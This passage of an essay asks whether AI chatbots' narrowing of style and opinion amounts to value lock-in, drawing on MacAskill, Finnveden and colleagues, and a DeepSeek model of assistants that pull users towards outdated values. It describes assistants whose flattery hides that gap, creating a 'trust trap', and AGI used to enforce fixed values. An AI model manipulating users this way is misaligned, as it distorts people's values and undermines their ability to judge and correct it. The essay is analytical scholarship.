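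DeepSeek's models show how much a developer can change without training a new base model. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in only 7. Most of the difference came from V3.2 spreading its answers more widely, which Parikh attributes to the later training. There is no evidence that DeepSeek was aiming for variety, and the two V4 models that followed were much more conventional again.

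## Does this amount to value lock-in?

DeepSeek's models became more varied with one release and more conventional with the next, apparently without anyone intending either change. A locked-in state should be harder to leave than that. But writers use "lock-in" to mean several different things, and people who have picked up a habit from a model may find it hard to drop, even if the model itself is easy to change.

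### What the main sources mean by lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea of value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which defines it as an event that makes a value system persist for an extremely long time. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes the book's main comparison, of history to molten glass that can take many shapes until it cools. MacAskill's example is China, where rival philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, the culture had become much harder to change. He thinks the whole world is now in a similarly open period, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could end it.

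*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows in his 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organization. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors. They might have ended up with any of many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The outcome can be settled long before it arrives, just as a chess game can be decided many moves before checkmate.

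In his essay, MacAskill treats lock-in as a matter of degree, since no clear line separates a large drop in uncertainty from a small one. He prefers to ask whether an event's effects might easily not have happened, last for a good part of civilization's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse. He also thinks a state can be locked in even when escape is possible, because a ruler who could change a society's values but never wants to will keep them in place just as well.

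*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses "value-lock" to mean something much smaller. Social movements change how people talk about an issue. As Black Lives Matter grew, for instance, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote the articles sooner, and updated articles on older cases. A language model trained before such a change still reflects the older attitudes, and products that rely on it keep them in circulation.

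| Source | What becomes fixed | Who holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What We Owe the Future* | A value system | Society as a whole | An extremely long time |
| *AGI and Lock-in* | A much smaller set of possible values | All powerful actors | The long run |
| Qiu and colleagues | Ideas, values or beliefs | A population | Persistently, with no set length |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues | Older social attitudes | Products that rely on language models | Until developers update the model |

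### Dominance, persistence and resistance to correction

All these definitions require something to become fixed for a while, and the stricter ones also require it to be a dominant value that resists correction. Some habits are certainly dominant in models' answers, such as using a river as the metaphor for time. They are not dominant in people's unaided language, where the good evidence covers only a few dozen words, and nobody has measured how far people's tastes have moved. *AGI and Lock-in* defines value lock-in in terms of powerful actors, so tastes could change worldwide without bringing that kind of lock-in any closer.

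ChatGPT has been public for only four years, so nobody could yet have observed a style persisting for generations. A definition based on uncertainty partly avoids this problem, because we can ask whether the range of likely outcomes has already shrunk. We probably can't predict how most English prose will read in 2126 any more confidently today than we could in 2021. If anything, the range of possibilities has grown, since AI may change who writes and who reads.

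Developers can correct a habit once they decide to, as OpenAI did with the goblins. This doesn't rule out lock-in, which for MacAskill includes states that people could leave but never do. Companies have easy ways to make answers more varied, but most chatbots' default answers are as narrow as before. On a very small scale, this resembles a society that nobody in power wants to change. But the rulers MacAskill describes are committed to their values, whereas companies presumably don't care about rivers and lighthouses and would drop them if enough customers complained.

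### How a style could last without enforcement

A convention can last for generations without government backing. Piano tuners have used nearly the same system, equal temperament, for more than a century, and many Western listeners hear the alternatives as out of tune. Most of those listeners grew up with the system rather than choosing it, and musicians have a reason to keep it because their instruments have to play together.

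*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson's review of the book, separates two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and forbid departures from them, or competition among many independent groups could gradually favour the fittest values. Convergence among chatbots is closer to the second process, since nobody is in charge of it. Hanson quotes MacAskill's argument that values would be under much less pressure to change if the whole world had converged on them.

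Several features of the AI industry could produce such convergence. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, notes that companies often reuse the same base models, training data and designs, either because they trust "proven" systems or because a few large providers dominate the market. A bias in one widely used model can then spread to everything built on it. Developers also train new models on the output of other companies' chatbots, so a user who switches may find the same habits. More than a billion people now use AI, few of them change the defaults, and AI influences more of what people write than any publisher or school system ever has.

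These systems also shape people's preferences and then learn from the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model people with personal AI assistants in a society whose circumstances keep changing. For one person, leaving out social influence and random variation, the changes at each step are

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

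change in M = λ(V − M)

where V is the person's values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the values that would best suit present conditions. The person learns from experience at the rate w, and the assistant updates its model at the rate λ. The number α, which the paper calls alignment strength, measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person back towards the values it has on record. If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up behind them by a fixed number of steps:

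lag = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the paper's default learning rate of 0.05, a person without an assistant lags by 20 steps. The next table shows how much lag the assistant adds.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's updating rate (λ) | Person's lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,020 |

So a strong pull does little harm if the assistant updates quickly, but a great deal if it updates slowly. The person may not notice the harm. In the model, people trust the assistant when its picture of their values is accurate, and the steady gap between that picture (M) and their values (V) depends on the speed of change and on λ, but not on the strength of the pull (α). A stronger pull therefore leaves people further out of date without making the assistant seem less reliable. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap,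 and show that flattery hides the remaining gap, which makes the trap harder to escape.

The paper connects its results to value lock-in, but in most cases its equations describe a delay. In one simulation, conditions changed suddenly, and a population with α at 0.5 was still poorly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations imply that about 37% of the gap to the new values would remain at that point, compared with 6% when α is 0.1, and that both gaps would keep closing. The gap becomes permanent only if λ is zero, meaning the assistant never updates. With α at 0.5, the person would then stop about a tenth of the way to the new values.

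The simplified model also leaves out the easiest form of resistance, which is to weaken the assistant's influence by using it less. In the model, people use the assistant less when they stop trusting it, and this changes how well they do, but the assistant influences their values just as strongly even if they hardly use it. There may also be no E for taste, since conditions rarely make one metaphor the right one.

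A style could also last because the alternatives disappear. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) considers people who build websites by describing them to a chatbot. If most new sites use the chatbot's default look, later models will train on those sites, and niche or culturally specific designs could effectively vanish from what the models produce. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a finding, and notes that worries about uniform web design are not new.

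Together these points make a respectable case for concern, because the alternatives could fade without anyone suppressing them.

### What stands in the way

In MacAskill's main route to permanent lock-in, a dominant world power writes a constitution, trains an AGI to enforce it, and stores copies of the AGI in several places. If later versions interpret the constitution differently, the original can be reloaded to check them. Chatbot companies, by contrast, replace their models every few months and let the old stylistic habits change.

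Schliesser points out that most of the book's examples of long-lasting values are, by MacAskill's own account, effects of conquest. He also objects that MacAskill treats technology as a cause of lock-in and pays too little attention to the institutions that keep a culture diverse. Writing, for example, made ideas last longer, but it also produced far more of them. This objection applies well to chatbots, because the same technology could support one house style or thousands, depending on how companies train it and what customers will pay for.

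Users can also easily abandon a chatbot's style, but only if they notice they have picked it up. Anyone who dislikes a chatbot's metaphor can write a different one, and some podcasters may have dropped the word "delve" for similar reasons.

Competition does not reliably prevent homogenization. It gives a small company a reason to sell a distinctive style, as Black Forest Labs did with its "opinionated" image generator. But it can also lead rivals to design for the same average customer, and competing companies' models have become somewhat more alike since 2023.

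Frequent retraining weakens the argument about value-lock. Bender, Gebru and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up with social change, though they thought fine-tuning might help. Companies now release updated models every few months. In one test of global opinion described earlier, a model's answers were closest to the most recent wave of surveys, the opposite of what we would expect under value-lock. But although retraining makes change possible, it doesn't make it likely. A new model trained on the same web and similar examples may well produce the river again. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also note that social movements with little media coverage leave few traces in the data, and more frequent training would not fix that.

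History is perhaps the best reason to expect reversal. In 1863 the jury of the official Paris exhibition, which could make or ruin a painter's career, rejected thousands of works, including paintings by Manet. Within about two generations, museums and collectors prized the painters such juries had rejected. That jury had more power over French painting than any chatbot has over prose. Styles can also return after centuries. In the 1920s Monotype revived a Venetian typeface from the 1490s, and publishers still use it.

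MacAskill responds to arguments from history that past change does not guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles. This is fair for a world with AGI-enforced institutions or immortal rulers, which would remove causes of change that have always existed. It is much less convincing for prose style under present conditions, because new generations still get bored with their parents' tastes and find old books.

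On balance, nothing is in place that would keep a style fixed for centuries, and the forces that usually end fashions still operate.

### Whether taste is a value

A permanent style would be value lock-in only if taste is a value. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) explains the distinction between thin and thick concepts. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "bad", express a judgment with almost no description, while thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "honest", combine the two.

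Much of the vocabulary of taste is thick in this sense. A reader who calls a passage pretentious, manipulative or sincere is judging the writer's conduct as well as the sentences. George Orwell objected to the political prose of the 1940s largely on moral grounds. He thought vague, ready-made phrases helped people defend killings they would not have defended in plain words. A taste for plain prose can therefore express a commitment to honesty.

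Other tastes carry no such commitment. Someone who prefers the river to the pickpocket probably has no reason to give and would not think less of a person who chose the pickpocket. One rough test is whether people can defend their preference with reasons they expect others to take seriously.

The habits described so far differ on this test. Lighthouses and the name Elara are matters of taste. Some image scorers favour attractive faces even when users ask for something else, which is closer to a value because it affects whom people expect to see in pictures. The stock reply that it is up to each individual to decide whether bugs are real is even closer to a value.

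Preference data make these cases hard to tell apart. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score loses much of that content. Two raters might both choose a balanced answer about a political dispute, one because she thinks balance is fair and the other because the answer is shorter. Their choices look the same in the training data. A company could therefore entrench a value while believing it was only improving style.

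### Whether a narrower style brings narrower morals

Nobody has directly tested whether people whose writing becomes more alike also come to hold more similar moral views. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) offers the most useful comparison, from computer programming. AI coding assistants seem to have made code more uniform in style and detail, while programmers' overall approaches to problems remain diverse. For example, more programs now use 42 as a random seed, the arbitrary starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable.

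The paper attributes the difference to what people delegate. Programmers let the assistant write the code, so the code becomes uniform, but they still decide how to approach the problem. If they also delegated that decision, their approaches would probably converge too. The same explanation fits the experiment with Indian and American writers, in which suggestions affected how people described their choices more than what they chose. It also suggests that moral convergence is most likely when people delegate moral decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to write to an estranged brother delegates part of such a decision, while someone who asks it to polish the letter delegates the wording.

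Programming is an easier case, however, because a test can show whether code works regardless of its style. In a story, the details may convey values. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse and found that, unless told otherwise, it usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, same-sex relationships became more common. In some stories that began with a nurse and "his partner", the model still made the nurse female. A user who accepts the default story lets the model choose the characters' genders and sexuality as well as the wording, perhaps without realizing it.

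Models offer a narrower range of positions than they could, as Olmo 3's answers on contested topics showed, and biased writing assistants can shift users' opinions. But shifting opinions doesn't necessarily make them less varied, since an assistant that pulled people away from a dominant view would make a group more diverse. The link from uniform style to uniform morals is therefore plausible where people let a model make judgements for them, but weak where they only let it choose the wording.

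### When people prefer the result

If tastes did converge on one style and people liked it, one could argue that nothing was lost, because nobody forced the style on them, each person is more satisfied than before, and critics are only defending their own taste.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society needs different "experiments of living", partly because people learn from each other's experiments. When a writer tries an odd metaphor, others learn something even if it fails, and they gain a new option if it succeeds. Each reader's satisfaction with the river doesn't include this benefit to others. Mill also thought that choosing for oneself exercises judgement, which weakens when people merely follow custom. That would be a loss even if everyone ended up making the same choice.

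Mill's example suggests that such fears do not always come true. He complained that people of different ranks and trades, who had once lived in different worlds, now read and saw the same things, and he blamed education, commerce and better transport. English writing was still varied over the following century. But Mill also feared that people who have not seen diversity for a while soon become unable to imagine it, and readers who grew up with chatbots might be a better test of that fear than the Victorians were.

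Another reply is to question the preferences themselves. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people can stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach must be sour. Satisfying these "adaptive preferences", as Elster called them, is weak evidence that someone is well off, since people have them only because their options are poor. Li, citing the economist Amartya Sen, makes a related point about preferences that people adapt to constrained circumstances.

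Elster's idea fits chatbots only partly. Rough or ornate prose is still easy to find, so readers who prefer smooth prose are not adapting to a shortage. They may instead have grown used to what they see most. The idea would fit better if someone's school or employer offered only one assistant and graded work by its standards. Elster's distinction between adaptation and learning suggests that a preference caused only by a lack of options should reverse when the options return, while one formed by experience should last. Researchers could test this by giving people a wide range of prose styles for several months and seeing whether their preferences change.

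Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for AI. They argue that the sum of many people's stated preferences may not match what is valuable, good for people or morally acceptable. They propose that developers instead train each system to meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. They present this as a research agenda, not a decisive proof.

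The proposal would allow both sameness and variety in style. A system that drafts tenancy agreements should write nearly identical ones, because tenants and courts benefit from familiar terms. A writing tutor has a duty to help students develop their own ways of writing, so a tutor that led them all to write the same way would be failing even if every student preferred it. It is hard to decide who should set the standards. Li warns that negotiation puts the burden on the groups affected, and that some have much better means of taking part than others.

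Measuring preferences by choices can also make them look firmer than they are. Li cites a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. A person who wavers between two styles has not really endorsed the one they happened to click.

Shared standards can be progress, which is a stronger argument for convergence than satisfaction. Standard spelling makes reading easier, and almost nobody regrets that most countries now condemn slavery. Patients would gain if one clear way of explaining a diagnosis replaced a hundred clumsy ones. Rios-Sialer, who argues against homogenization, accepts that developers deliberately make models more uniform when they train them to avoid harm, though he doubts that they can do so without side effects.

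Tomašev and colleagues cite Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem in favour of diversity, but the theorem also shows when losing diversity is harmless. According to the theorem, the squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the true number is 10 and three people guess 6, 10 and 17. Their average guess is 11, so the group's squared error is 1, while the members' average squared error is about 21.7. If all three guess 11 instead, the members' average squared error falls to 1 and the group's stays at 1. More varied guesses make the group more accurate only if they increase the variance by more than they increase the members' average squared error.

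That argument works best for questions with a known target. In taste and morals, people often discover what is worth aiming for by trying things, as Mill said, which is a reason to keep some dissent even around standards that seem right. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill prefers open-minded values to narrow ones if lock-in has to happen, but would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether. The convergence on condemning slavery came after long public debate, which a society that had locked in its eighteenth-century values could not have had.

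How people converge therefore matters as much as whether they like where they end up. A shared standard is probably an improvement if people have seen the alternatives, can give reasons for their choice and could still change their minds. If they like a style because they see it every day as the default, their approval is much weaker evidence. Protecting variety by force is also risky. Hanson argues that a central body strong enough to limit competition between values could itself freeze them, and a regulator that decided which kinds of diversity chatbots must offer would face a mild version of that problem.

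### Instance, early stage, analogy or warning sign

People who connect the narrowing of AI output with value lock-in may be making any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

The narrowing does not yet meet the definitions of lock-in given by MacAskill or by Finnveden and his coauthors, because no set of values has become dominant through chatbots and the range of long-run possibilities has not visibly shrunk. An instance of value-lock, a weaker idea, would be easy to find if one existed. Researchers could choose an issue on which public attitudes changed after a model's training data ended, and check whether products that rely on the model still reflect the older attitudes.

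The present narrowing of taste is an early stage of lock-in only if it leads to a state that is much harder to change. MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity shows how that would have to happen. A government might at first be able to secure its power for only ten years, then use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Its hold becomes permanent if each period makes the next one safer.

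If a style has a 90% chance of surviving each new generation of models, its chance of surviving twenty generations is about 12%. If the risk of losing it starts at 10% but halves with every generation, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. Evidence of an early stage of lock-in would therefore be evidence that correction is becoming harder. Developers might find that the same habit took more effort to remove from each new base model, or readers might become less willing to try other styles. Some recent base models readily write like chatbots, which hints that such habits are becoming harder to remove, but nobody has measured the trend. The rise and fall of "delve" suggests instead that they can still be corrected.

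MacAskill's essay also describes a route to lock-in that would not depend on human taste. He expects that most future minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences people design, and he worries that designers could entrench the moral views of their time by training every new mind to hold them. Preference training is already a crude way of doing this. If such systems came to hold power, the narrowing of their views would matter even if chatbots had never influenced human taste. But this outcome depends on how developers train future systems, and one-sided moral views would matter far more than narrow aesthetic preferences.

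An analogy needs the least evidence, because it requires only that two processes work in similar ways. In both, a system learns what people value, reinforces it, and makes other options less visible. The model by Tomašev and colleagues is useful as an analogy because it shows that slow updating and strong influence are dangerous in combination. But an analogy doesn't show how likely lock-in is, and this one breaks down over enforcement, which MacAskill's most worrying scenarios mainly depend on.

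A warning sign of lock-in has to be more likely if lock-in is coming than if it isn't. Narrower output is a poor warning sign because ordinary training would produce it in either case. Someone who gives lock-in a 5% chance might expect narrower output with 95% probability if lock-in is coming and 85% if it isn't. Seeing narrower output should then raise their estimate only to about 5.6%.

How companies respond is more informative. If users clearly objected to a narrowing of moral or political views, and the major companies left it in place for years even though remedies cost little, that would suggest market pressure cannot correct such systems. So far, OpenAI has removed the goblins, but the less visible loss of variety has persisted, and it is unclear whether companies would act if more people noticed it.
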